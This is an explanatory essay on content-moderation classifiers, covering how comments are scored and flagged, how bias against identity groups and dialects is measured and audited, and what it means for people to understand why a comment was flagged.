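# Interpretability in content moderation: can people understand why a comment was flagged?

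## How a comment is flagged and how bias against groups is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website shows, restricts or removes. Newspapers, forums and social networks receive more comments than their staff can read, so many run each comment through a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort text into categories. Some classifiers detect toxic comments, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. Others detect hate speech, abuse aimed at people because of a group characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A classifier's flag marks a comment as probably breaking a rule and needing to be reviewed, hidden or removed.

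Classifiers often flag a comment by giving it a score, without a reason. One proposal is that they should also name the target group, the group that the comment is directed at or about. Supporters hope this will help people understand flags and reduce classifiers' errors against particular groups. Only studies of readers can show whether people understand a flag, and checking whether errors fall evenly across groups requires statistical analysis of many scores.

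### From text to action

The comment "I am a gay person, ask me anything" is harmless. It follows a template that Dixon, Li and colleagues wrote to test a toxicity classifier at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds moderation tools (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017).

Software first cuts the comment into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers of a neural network then combine these lists into a single list for the whole comment, its internal representation. The last layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). If z is 1.45, the score is 0.81.

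The weights come from training. People label thousands of comments as toxic or not, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the comments labelled toxic tend to score high. This procedure does not distinguish words that make a comment toxic from words that merely appear often in toxic comments.

Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free scoring service that opened in 2017 and became the standard tool of its kind, gave each comment a score that Jigsaw described as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. A score of 0.81 does not mean that a comment is 81% toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, a mix that no real discussion resembles. According to the paper, the score tracks neither severity nor the share of readers who would object. Jigsaw's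 guidance warned that a comment scored at 0.9 is not necessarily more toxic than one at 0.7.

The platform then picks a threshold. Our comment would be flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. The platform also decides what to do next, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes several arrangements. A site with few staff may automatically delete everything above the threshold. Another may send human moderators every flagged comment with its score, or only comments with scores close to the threshold. Platforms can also temporarily hold a comment, age-restrict it or stop recommending it.

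How a site acts on a classifier's scores affects fairness as well as workload. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives high scores to any comment containing "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people can no longer discuss subjects where the word comes up naturally. If a site reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, the same comments may appear earlier than others, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. If the site publishes reviewed comments in one batch, the skewed scores may not harm authors. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish "unintended bias", a property of the model, from "unfairness", a property of its use.

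Suppose the platform hides our comment. The author may ask why, and in some jurisdictions the platform must answer. To appeal or rephrase, the author needs to know which rule the comment supposedly broke and which part broke it. The moderator who handles the appeal has to decide whether to trust the classifier in this case. An internal or external auditor wants to know whether the word "gay" caused the flag and whether the same thing happens to other comments.

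A score of 0.81 doesn't explain to a commenter, a moderator or an auditor why a comment was flagged. A classifier could give that score to an insult, a threat, or a harmless sentence with one unlucky word in it. An auditor can change that word and score the sentence again, but commenters and moderators rarely have the means to do this. In an example from a tutorial by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, "I am a lesbian" scored 0.51 and "I am a man" scored 0.2. The difference points to the identity word as the cause, which neither score could do alone.

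### Counting errors

A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses. Suppose 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and the classifier flags 100 comments, 60 of them toxic. It has made 40 false positives among the 920 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 4.3%, and 20 false negatives among the 80 toxic ones, a false negative rate of 25%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, here 60%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, here 75%.

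Four flags in ten are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 4.3%, because harmless comments far outnumber toxic ones. The rates also cover the whole collection, so finding bias requires computing them separately for each group. If only 20 of the 920 harmless comments mention gay people, the classifier could flag all 20 and the overall false positive rate could still be 4.3%.

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three different patterns in those rates.

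**Flagging harmless identity mentions.** An identity mention is a word or phrase that refers to a group, whether or not the comment attacks that group. Dixon and colleagues found that early versions of their classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and "queer" appeared in 0.30% and 0.06%. The figures for "black" were nearly equal, at 0.7% and 0.6%. The training data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

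To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected terms to the training data. They also trained a control model with the same number of randomly chosen passages. To measure bias, they calculated the false positive rate for each of some fifty identity terms and added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. This total fell by about 29% with the targeted passages and rose by about 5% in the control, so the improvement came from balancing the data rather than adding more of it. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed, but considerable gaps between terms remained.

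**Missing attacks on some groups.** Classifiers also produce false negatives, which leave the people under attack unprotected. Attacks without slurs are particularly hard to catch. For example, a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin is racist, but it contains no insult and names no group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-flagging and missed attacks have the same cause, which is that moderation relies on vocabulary rather than on what a message does. They concede that most evidence for the two errors comes from different populations, so the common cause is partly an inference. They also warn that a platform that makes its classifier less sensitive to spare one community's harmless comments removes some of that community's protection, which is true whether or not the two errors share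 a cause.

**Bias against dialects.** A classifier can flag comments in some dialects more often than others, even when the comments don't mention any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier labelled 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, against 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. With a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The researchers estimated dialect from word choice, which is an imperfect proxy, but they also ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their own race, and it was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by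 African American authors offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same tendency in all of them.

Part of the dialect problem comes from the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues showed crowdworkers 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share was 33.1% among workers who saw a note on the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. If labellers mark a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct, so the 46.3% error rate may well be an underestimate.

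The three patterns require different data. Auditors can find over-flagged identity mentions if they sort comments by the groups mentioned. Finding missed attacks requires a collection of real attacks, including indirect ones. Detecting dialect bias requires some knowledge of how authors write or who they are. A classifier that identifies the group mentioned in a comment doesn't directly help with dialect bias, because "Wussup" doesn't mention a group.

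### Measuring bias without a threshold

False positive and false negative rates change whenever a platform moves its threshold. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1.0 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

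In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) adapted AUC to measure bias against groups. They divided the test comments into those that mention a given group (the subgroup) and the rest (the background), then divided each part into toxic ("positive") and non-toxic ("negative") comments. They computed three AUCs, each comparing a different combination of these parts.

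| Measure | Toxic comments come from | Non-toxic comments come from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the subgroup | the subgroup | the classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the subgroup | harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments on other subjects, so false positives are likely |
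| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the subgroup | the background | toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments on other subjects, so false negatives are likely |

BPSN AUC is the measure most relevant to our comment. Suppose three toxic comments that do not mention gay people score 0.92, 0.74 and 0.55, and three harmless comments that do mention gay people score 0.81 (ours), 0.60 and 0.20. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives nine pairs, and BPSN AUC is the share of pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher. The toxic comment at 0.92 scores higher than all three harmless ones, the one at 0.74 scores higher than all but ours, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than only the comment at 0.20. That makes six pairs out of nine, so BPSN AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

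No threshold works well on these six comments. A threshold high enough to leave our comment unflagged misses two of the three toxic comments, and one low enough to catch all the toxic comments also flags two of the three harmless ones. If the classifier gave our comment 0.40 and nothing else changed, eight of the nine pairs would be in the right order and BPSN AUC would rise to 0.89.

Suppose the example also includes three toxic comments about gay people, with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88. All three outscore every harmless comment in the subgroup, so Subgroup AUC is a perfect 1.0. But all of the group's comments, toxic and harmless, score too high, and this shows only in comparison with the background.

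Borkan and colleagues found this pattern in Perspective, their employer's product. On 77,000 template sentences, the first version of its toxicity model had a Subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay" but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than chance. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples of the kind Dixon and colleagues had introduced, had BPSN AUCs of 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual".

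A classifier with nine groups has nine BPSN AUCs, and developers like to have one number to improve. According to *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), the usual summary, the generalized mean of bias AUCs, came from a public competition that Jigsaw's researchers ran on the Kaggle website. *HateXplain* (2020), which presents a hate speech dataset, gives the formula. For N groups whose values are m₁ to m_N, and a chosen power p,

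M_p = [ (m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_N^p) / N ]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. A negative p gives low values more influence. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.57, the ordinary average is still 0.91, while p = −5 gives 0.80. The summary therefore penalises a classifier that fails one group badly, but identifying that group requires the separate values.

AUC detects a shift in scores only if it puts a toxic and a harmless comment in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure, the negative average equality gap, that compares the scores of harmless comments about a group with those of other harmless comments. A gap of 0 would mean equal treatment, and 0.5 is the maximum. For "gay", the gap went from 0.48 to 0.47 between the two versions of the model, so even after the repair, a harmless comment containing the word scored higher than a harmless comment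 without it about 97% of the time. The repair had moved most harmless comments containing "gay" below the toxic ones, but they still scored well above other harmless comments. On a site with a strict threshold, they could still be flagged.

The repair also looked more effective on the template sentences than on real comments. The same team collected 1.8 million real comments, with labels for the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them, and found lower and more uneven values than on the templates. The newer model did better than the older one on short comments, where the developers had added most of their examples, but the two differed much less across comments of all lengths. On short comments, results did not improve for some of the groups for which the developers had added no examples, such as black and Asian people.

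### Commercial services in 2024

By 2024 all of this had been in print for at least five years, so companies that sell moderation had had time to act on it. The audit by Hartmann and colleagues is the broadest check on whether they did. Between March and August 2024, the team sent more than five million queries to five commercial services, using four datasets of labelled text. The audit looked at eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. The datasets ranged from Civil Comments, which consists of fairly long reader comments with mostly open abuse, to the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

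| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | Social Bias corpus: harmless flagged | Social Bias corpus: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
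| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more when the hostility was implicit. Perspective's good showing on Civil Comments deserves some discount, since Jigsaw published that dataset itself.

Half the comments in the test sets were toxic, which makes the services look more precise than they would be on a real site. In the full collection of 1.8 million comments, about 8% were toxic. At that proportion, and with its measured rates on Civil Comments, OpenAI's service would make about 60 correct flags and 157 wrong ones per 1,000 comments, a precision of about 27%. Perspective's precision would be about 68%. Real comments would probably be harder to classify, because the auditors kept only those Civil Comments on which all labellers agreed.

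Some of the errors come from where the threshold is set. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implicit hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, which means it ranked the statements fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful ones. Most of the companies gave their customers little or no advice on where to set the threshold.

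The auditors found large differences between groups. They measured performance on each group with pinned AUC, an older measure related to those above that mixes comments about the group with a random sample of all comments. On the Civil Comments dataset, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+ people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 flags were wrong. Attacks on disabled, Asian and Latinx people, however, often went undetected.

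To test whether identity words caused the errors, the auditors scored pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great". Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, while those with "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. Words for Latinx people tended to score slightly lower than the corresponding words for white people, which fits the missed attacks on that group. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the error rates because the rest of the sentence stays the same and the result does not depend on anyone's labels.

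Two of the auditors also read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of each service's false positives in the sample, and dialect for 1% to 7%. The low figure for dialect does not show that the services handle dialect well, because it depends on how much dialect the two source datasets contained, and the readers were unsure about a further 9% to 17% of cases. The audit covers only English, and the companies may have changed their models since.

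### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API, one of the five services, still works as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it.

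The available replacements keep much of the pipeline and some of its faults. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues review the main replacements. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its developers warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free and scores text in thirteen fixed categories, but the company can change the model without changing the name customers use to access it. Perspective had the same weakness. When researchers rescored one well-known test collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic. A commenter who appealed after such a change might find that nobody could reproduce the original score.

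Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that take a written policy and a comment as input and classify whether the comment violates the policy. A platform can use its own rules instead of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but the result then depends on the policy's wording, which platforms seldom record carefully.

Newer models have not closed the gaps between communities. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. The systems were less accurate than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.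 The team also found that reporting only false positives can make the language a system handles worst look the most fairly treated, because a system that rarely flags anything in a language also rarely flags harmless messages.

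## What it means to understand the cause of a decision

A common definition calls a model interpretable to the degree that a human can understand the cause of its decision. In *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, Biran and Cotton (2017) gave an earlier version, calling a system interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", either by looking inside the system or by reading an explanation it produces. Beisbart and Räz (2022) quote this passage in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical debate. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) defined interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller presented this as his own simple definition in the June 2017 preprint but credited Biran and Cotton in the final 2019 version. Christoph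 Molnar changed "observer" to "human" in *Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning.

Biran and Cotton's wording concerns a system's operations, while Miller's concerns a single decision. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Biran and Cotton held that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable, if the user learns nothing about its internal procedures. If a site tells a commenter that a comment broke the rules by attacking people for their sexual orientation, that may be a good justification, but it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. Under Miller's wording, a commenter could understand why one comment was removed and know little else about the model. Miller also treats interpretability as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. He still distinguishes it from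 justification, which explains why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made.

### Predicting a decision without understanding it

A rival definition is based on prediction rather than causes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if the people who use it can predict its results accurately and without much effort. Molnar's chapter describes this as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result". This definition is attractive because anyone can count correct predictions and time how long they take.

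Kim and colleagues ran a small pilot study of a method that summarises a collection of images by picking typical examples and some atypical ones. Participants saw six closely related groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new picture to one of them. They got 87.5% right after seeing typical and atypical examples, 75% after typical examples only, and 55% after the same number of random pictures. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, pointed out that there were only three or four participants. The task also didn't require them to anticipate a classifier's mistakes, which is the hard part in moderation.

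A toy classifier shows how predicting a decision can differ from understanding it. The classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and a constant of −1.35, and converts the total into a score with the logistic function. "Gay" has a weight of 2.8, "queer" 2.6, "idiots" 0.4 and every other word 0. The comment "I am a gay person, ask me anything" gets a total of 1.45 and a score of 0.81. The site flags this comment because it flags everything that scores above 0.7.

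Suppose a moderator learns how this classifier behaves from a single thread, where trolls keep posting "Gay people are idiots" and everyone else is talking about parking. The trolls' comments score 0.86 and the others 0.21. The moderator concludes that the classifier catches insults. That belief correctly predicts every decision on this thread, but it is wrong, because "Tall people are idiots" would score 0.28 and pass, while the harmless comment above is flagged. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, describes a similar case. If the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, an image classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will be accurate on new images from the same source.

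A person can understand why a classifier flagged one comment without being able to predict what else it will flag. Suppose an auditor replaces "gay" with "tall" in a comment and the score from a neural network falls below the threshold. The auditor has learned that the word made the difference in that comment, but still doesn't know whether the network would flag a birthday message to a gay friend, because the effect of a word in a network depends on the words around it. Ward, writing for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, separates understanding a system retrospectively, to find out what went wrong and why, from understanding it prospectively, to predict and prevent harm. A commenter's appeal mostly requires retrospective understanding, while a moderator deciding how far to rely on the classifier next week needs prospective understanding.

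### Which human?

Miller's observer could be anybody, but *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) makes interpretability depend on the person's role, by defining it as the level to which an agent gains information from a system and can make use of it. An engineer who reads that "gay" has a weight of 2.8 knows what is wrong with the toy classifier. Many commenters don't know that classifiers have weights. Moderators know the site's rules, but some may not know that members of a group use a particular slur among themselves as a friendly word. Without that knowledge, they can't tell that flagging this use is a mistake.

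Miller argues that the experts who build models are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation helps a lay user, and calls relying on their intuition "the inmates running the asylum". If a researcher finds an explanation clear, that is therefore little evidence that commenters will understand it.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli reserves "interpretable" for explanations that the person subject to a decision can understand, often in the terms we use for each other's behaviour. This definition suits appeals, since the commenter has to contest the decision. The danger in moderation is that an explanation can be easy to understand but false. "The system thought you were insulting someone" is easy to understand, but it would be false of the toy classifier, because nothing in the classifier corresponds to thinking that someone insulted anyone.

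### Which cause?

Philosophers disagree about what a cause is, and Miller reviews several accounts. In the counterfactual account, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Interventionist accounts define causation by what happens when someone changes the supposed cause.

By the counterfactual standard, the flag on "I am a gay person, ask me anything" has many causes. Without the word "gay", the comment would score 0.21. If that word had a weight of 1.5 instead of 2.8, the comment would score 0.54, which is also too low for a flag. The weight comes from the training data, and a dataset balanced as Dixon and colleagues proposed would have produced a lower one. The comment also would not have been flagged if the site had set its threshold at 0.9.

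These statements are all true, and different people can use them. The commenter can change only the word, an engineer can retrain the model on better data, and whoever runs the site can move the threshold. The philosopher Krishnan (2020), in a critique summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, complains that writers on interpretability rarely specify what people should understand. It might be the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it.

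The site's rule is a stranger candidate for the cause of a flag than the others. It is a cause in that the site runs a classifier because it has rules to enforce, but the toy classifier never receives the text of any rule. If the site tells the commenter "you broke rule 4", it offers a justification. The rule is also the cause of the flag only if a moderator or a model applied it to the comment. Beisbart and Räz suggest that people affected by an automated decision mostly want a justification. They add that giving reasons still requires some explanation of the decision, so a site can't leave out the mechanism altogether.

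Testing one word at a time can miss the cause of a flag. The toy classifier gives "Gay and queer people are welcome" a score of 0.98. Without "gay" the score is 0.78, and without "queer" it is 0.81, so neither deletion removes the flag. Under a simple counterfactual test, neither word counts as a cause. Miller describes a more careful definition by Halpern and Pearl, who treat a cause as a set of events. The events and the effect must both have happened, the effect must disappear under some other values for those events, and the set must contain nothing irrelevant. Here the cause is the pair of words, since deleting both lowers the score to 0.21.

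### What degree?

Miller defines interpretability as a degree of understanding but gives no unit for measuring it. In Molnar's chapter, one model is more interpretable than another if people find its decisions easier to comprehend. This comparison still requires a way to test how well people understand a decision. Asking them whether they understand it measures their confidence, and the moderator on the parking thread, for example, would have said yes.

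*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person "in understandable terms" and sorts evaluations of it into three levels by how close they come to real use.

An application-grounded evaluation has real users do their real job. For a moderation classifier, this could mean giving professional moderators a queue of actual comments, with explanations for some of them, and checking whether the explanations lead to fewer wrong removals. This is the most informative level of evaluation and the most expensive. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, and they need not be experts. Participants might read a comment and an explanation, then work out what the model decided or what change to the comment would reverse the decision. The pilot with the foxes is a human-grounded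 evaluation.

A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of words that an explanation highlights. This is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it is sensible once studies with people have shown that the proxy correlates with understanding. Without those studies, a better score is not evidence that people understand the decisions better. Much of the literature on flagged comments reports functionally grounded evaluations, so when a paper describes its classifier as explainable, it matters which type of evaluation supports the claim.

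### Why this comment rather than that one

The central finding of Miller's survey is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers only the first question, since being hot is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

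A commenter who asks "why did you flag my comment?" could have several foils in mind. Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber that separates contrasts between properties, between objects and between times. With the toy classifier, they come out like this:

| What the commenter wants to know | Kind of contrast | A relevant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did my comment get a flag rather than pass? | properties | The word "gay" raised its score from 0.21 to 0.81 |
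| Why mine, and not the reply "People like you are idiots"? | objects | The reply scored 0.28, because "idiots" has a much lower weight than "gay" |
| Why today, when the same comment passed last month? | times | The site has changed its model or its threshold |

An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. A commenter who is angry about the reply learns little from a notice that highlights "gay", because the unfairness lies in the low weight of "idiots". Contrasts also make the task easier, since an explainer has to find only what differs between the two cases, but the explainer has to know the foil. In a conversation, people infer it from tone and context or ask. The designer of an automatic notice has to guess which contrast most commenters have in mind. Falling back on "rather than not flagged" doesn't fully solve the problem, as Miller notes, because a complete answer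 would have to list every cause.

Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are content with one or two causes picked from a very large number. Users who appeal against a flag don't want an account of the logistic function. *Explain To Decide* (2023) says that a complete explanation of a deep neural network would have to reveal all of its internal parameters and the mathematics behind them. Miller therefore distinguishes attributing causes from explaining. A program that prints each word's contribution to the score attributes causes, but the reader still has to find the relevant part. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) similarly compares simplified copies of complex models to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations.

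Selecting which causes to give can be a problem, because the person who selects them may have different aims from the person who asks. Miller observes that a system designed to win trust might do better with a less likely but more convincing explanation. People who run a site and want fewer appeals have the same incentive.

### Is interpretability one thing?

Lipton (2016), in the first version of the *Mythos* essay, objected that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept". Lipton found that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that their motives and methods were diverse and sometimes in conflict. Lipton sorted the methods into two families.

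One kind of interpretability is transparency, which means understanding how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation, given the input and parameters, in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. The other kind is post hoc explanation, which people or programs produce after the decision and which may convey something useful without showing how the model works. Examples are a written reason, a picture of which inputs mattered, or a similar past case.

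A classifier can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The toy classifier is simulatable, since a person can do the sums above in a minute with a calculator, but a commenter who receives only a score of 0.81 still doesn't know the reason for it. Nobody can step through the workings of a human moderator's brain, but a moderator can give a reason for a decision. Lipton warns that people may well decide by one process and explain by another, so the reason a moderator gives may not be the cause of the decision.

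Beisbart and Räz report that Krishnan would largely do without the concept of interpretability, because people who want to detect discrimination or justify a model can pursue those aims directly. They think this conclusion is too quick, and compare interpretability to money, which is worth having because it serves so many purposes. They also discuss Erasmus and colleagues (2020), who hold that neural networks are already explainable, since anyone can describe a network as a chain of causes, and that the difficulty is to make this explanation understandable. Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists who try to make a model interpretable want to understand the model itself, and don't usually have an explanation that they want to simplify.

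The terms also remain unsettled outside philosophy. Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing. NIST (2021), the US government's standards agency, argues that they are distinct requirements and uses "interpretation" to mean relating an output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values.

Lipton's objection seems right about the word itself. Calling a classifier "interpretable" means very little until someone specifies who should understand which decision, and what they should then be able to do. Miller's definition is still useful because it at least includes an observer, a cause and a decision, which can be specified for each case.

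### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) went further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and build models that people can understand from the start. Beisbart and Räz quote her warning that post hoc explanations "are often not reliable, and can be misleading". Part of her argument concerns developers who explain a complex classifier with a simpler one that imitates it. If the two always agreed, the site could just use the simpler one. If they agree on 90% of comments, then for one comment in ten the explanation accounts for a decision that the classifier didn't make. Even where the two agree, they may have reached the decision in different ways. A model that is interpretable by design avoids these problems because its explanation is the calculation itself.

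The toy classifier is such a model, and it shows both the appeal of Rudin's position and its limits. Anyone can see its bias from the list of weights, where "gay" counts seven times as much as "idiots", and a developer could quickly correct it. But a real list would have tens of thousands of words. Lipton points out that linear models and decision trees can grow too large for anyone to understand, and that a compact neural network may then be more transparent. Single weights are also less meaningful than they look. In Lipton's example, the weight that connects vaccination with the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems. The weight of "gay" would similarly change if the developer added pairs of words to the model.

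The toy classifier would give an indirect attack, such as the racist sentence about melanin, a score of 0.21, the same as a comment about parking. Catching it requires a model that accounts for how words combine, and people find such models hard to read. Rudin's argument is therefore more persuasive for decisions based on a few meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, than for decisions about comments.

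Another reply, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), is that a model's design does not prove it is "inherently interpretable", so developers have to verify that claim like any other. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) concedes that recent studies have exposed limitations in current post hoc methods but defends the approach as a way of learning from complex models in science. This defence is weaker for moderation, because a scientist can test a doubtful explanation with an experiment, whereas a commenter has one notice about one comment and usually no access to the classifier.

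### Convincing explanations can be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to stop confusing an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, with its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the model's decision. Researchers have devised numerical scores for both, but the distinction matters even without them.

The toy classifier flags "Gay people are idiots" with a score of 0.86. It would also flag "Gay people are teachers", with a score of 0.81, so the word "idiots" contributes very little. If the site highlighted "idiots" to explain the flag, almost everyone would accept the explanation, because that word is what makes the comment abusive. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would hide the classifier's bias, because the author, the moderator and perhaps the auditor would believe that the classifier reacts to insults.

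An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Highlighting "gay" in "I am a gay person, ask me anything" shows exactly what the toy classifier responded to, but readers would find it an absurd reason to flag the comment. An auditor should see this explanation because it exposes a fault in the classifier. If developers choose explanation methods by asking people which explanations look best, they will tend to discard the methods that expose such faults.

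Explanations can be unfaithful even if no one is dishonest. This happens when the program that produces them learns from something other than how the classifier actually works. Lipton describes a system in which one model makes decisions and a second, trained on reasons that people had given, writes the explanations. Its training rewards the second model for sounding like a person and doesn't penalise it for being wrong about the first model. Similarly, a classifier that learns to mark the words that human labellers marked may get very good at finding the words people would give as a reason, while its score depends on something else.

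Jacovi and Goldberg advise against having people judge faithfulness by looking at explanations. People can judge whether a reason would be a good one, but they can't see whether the model used it. If they could, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read will leave something out.

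Lipton raised the same problem for law, asking how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". Lipton suggested that, to be useful in an appeal, an explanation should make claims that someone could show to be false, and that there should be a way to contest those claims and change the decision if they are. Unlike "Your comment violated our community standards", the explanation "The classifier flagged your comment because of the word 'idiots'" makes a claim that someone could show to be false, and it is false in the example above.

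### Two tests

Two simple experiments can make Miller's definition concrete, one with people and one without.

In the prediction test, people see a comment, the classifier's decision and an explanation. The experimenter then changes the comment and asks them to predict the new decision. A comparison group does the same without the explanation, because people can guess some decisions from common sense. If the first group does no better than the second, the explanation has not improved their understanding in any way they can use.

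How much the test reveals depends on which changed comments it includes. "Tall people are idiots" and "Gay people are teachers" would have exposed the moderator's mistake on the parking thread, because someone who believes that the classifier looks for insults gets both wrong. More insults to gay people would not have exposed it. The set also needs a fair mixture of flagged and unflagged comments, because on an ordinary site a person who answers "not flagged" every time will be right about most comments without understanding the classifier.

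In the intervention test, the experimenter changes the stated cause, leaves the rest of the comment unchanged and runs the classifier again. If the stated cause is the word "idiots" and the classifier still flags the comment after that word is replaced, the explanation is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues swapped words in the same way in their audit, but they were looking for bias and had no explanations to check.

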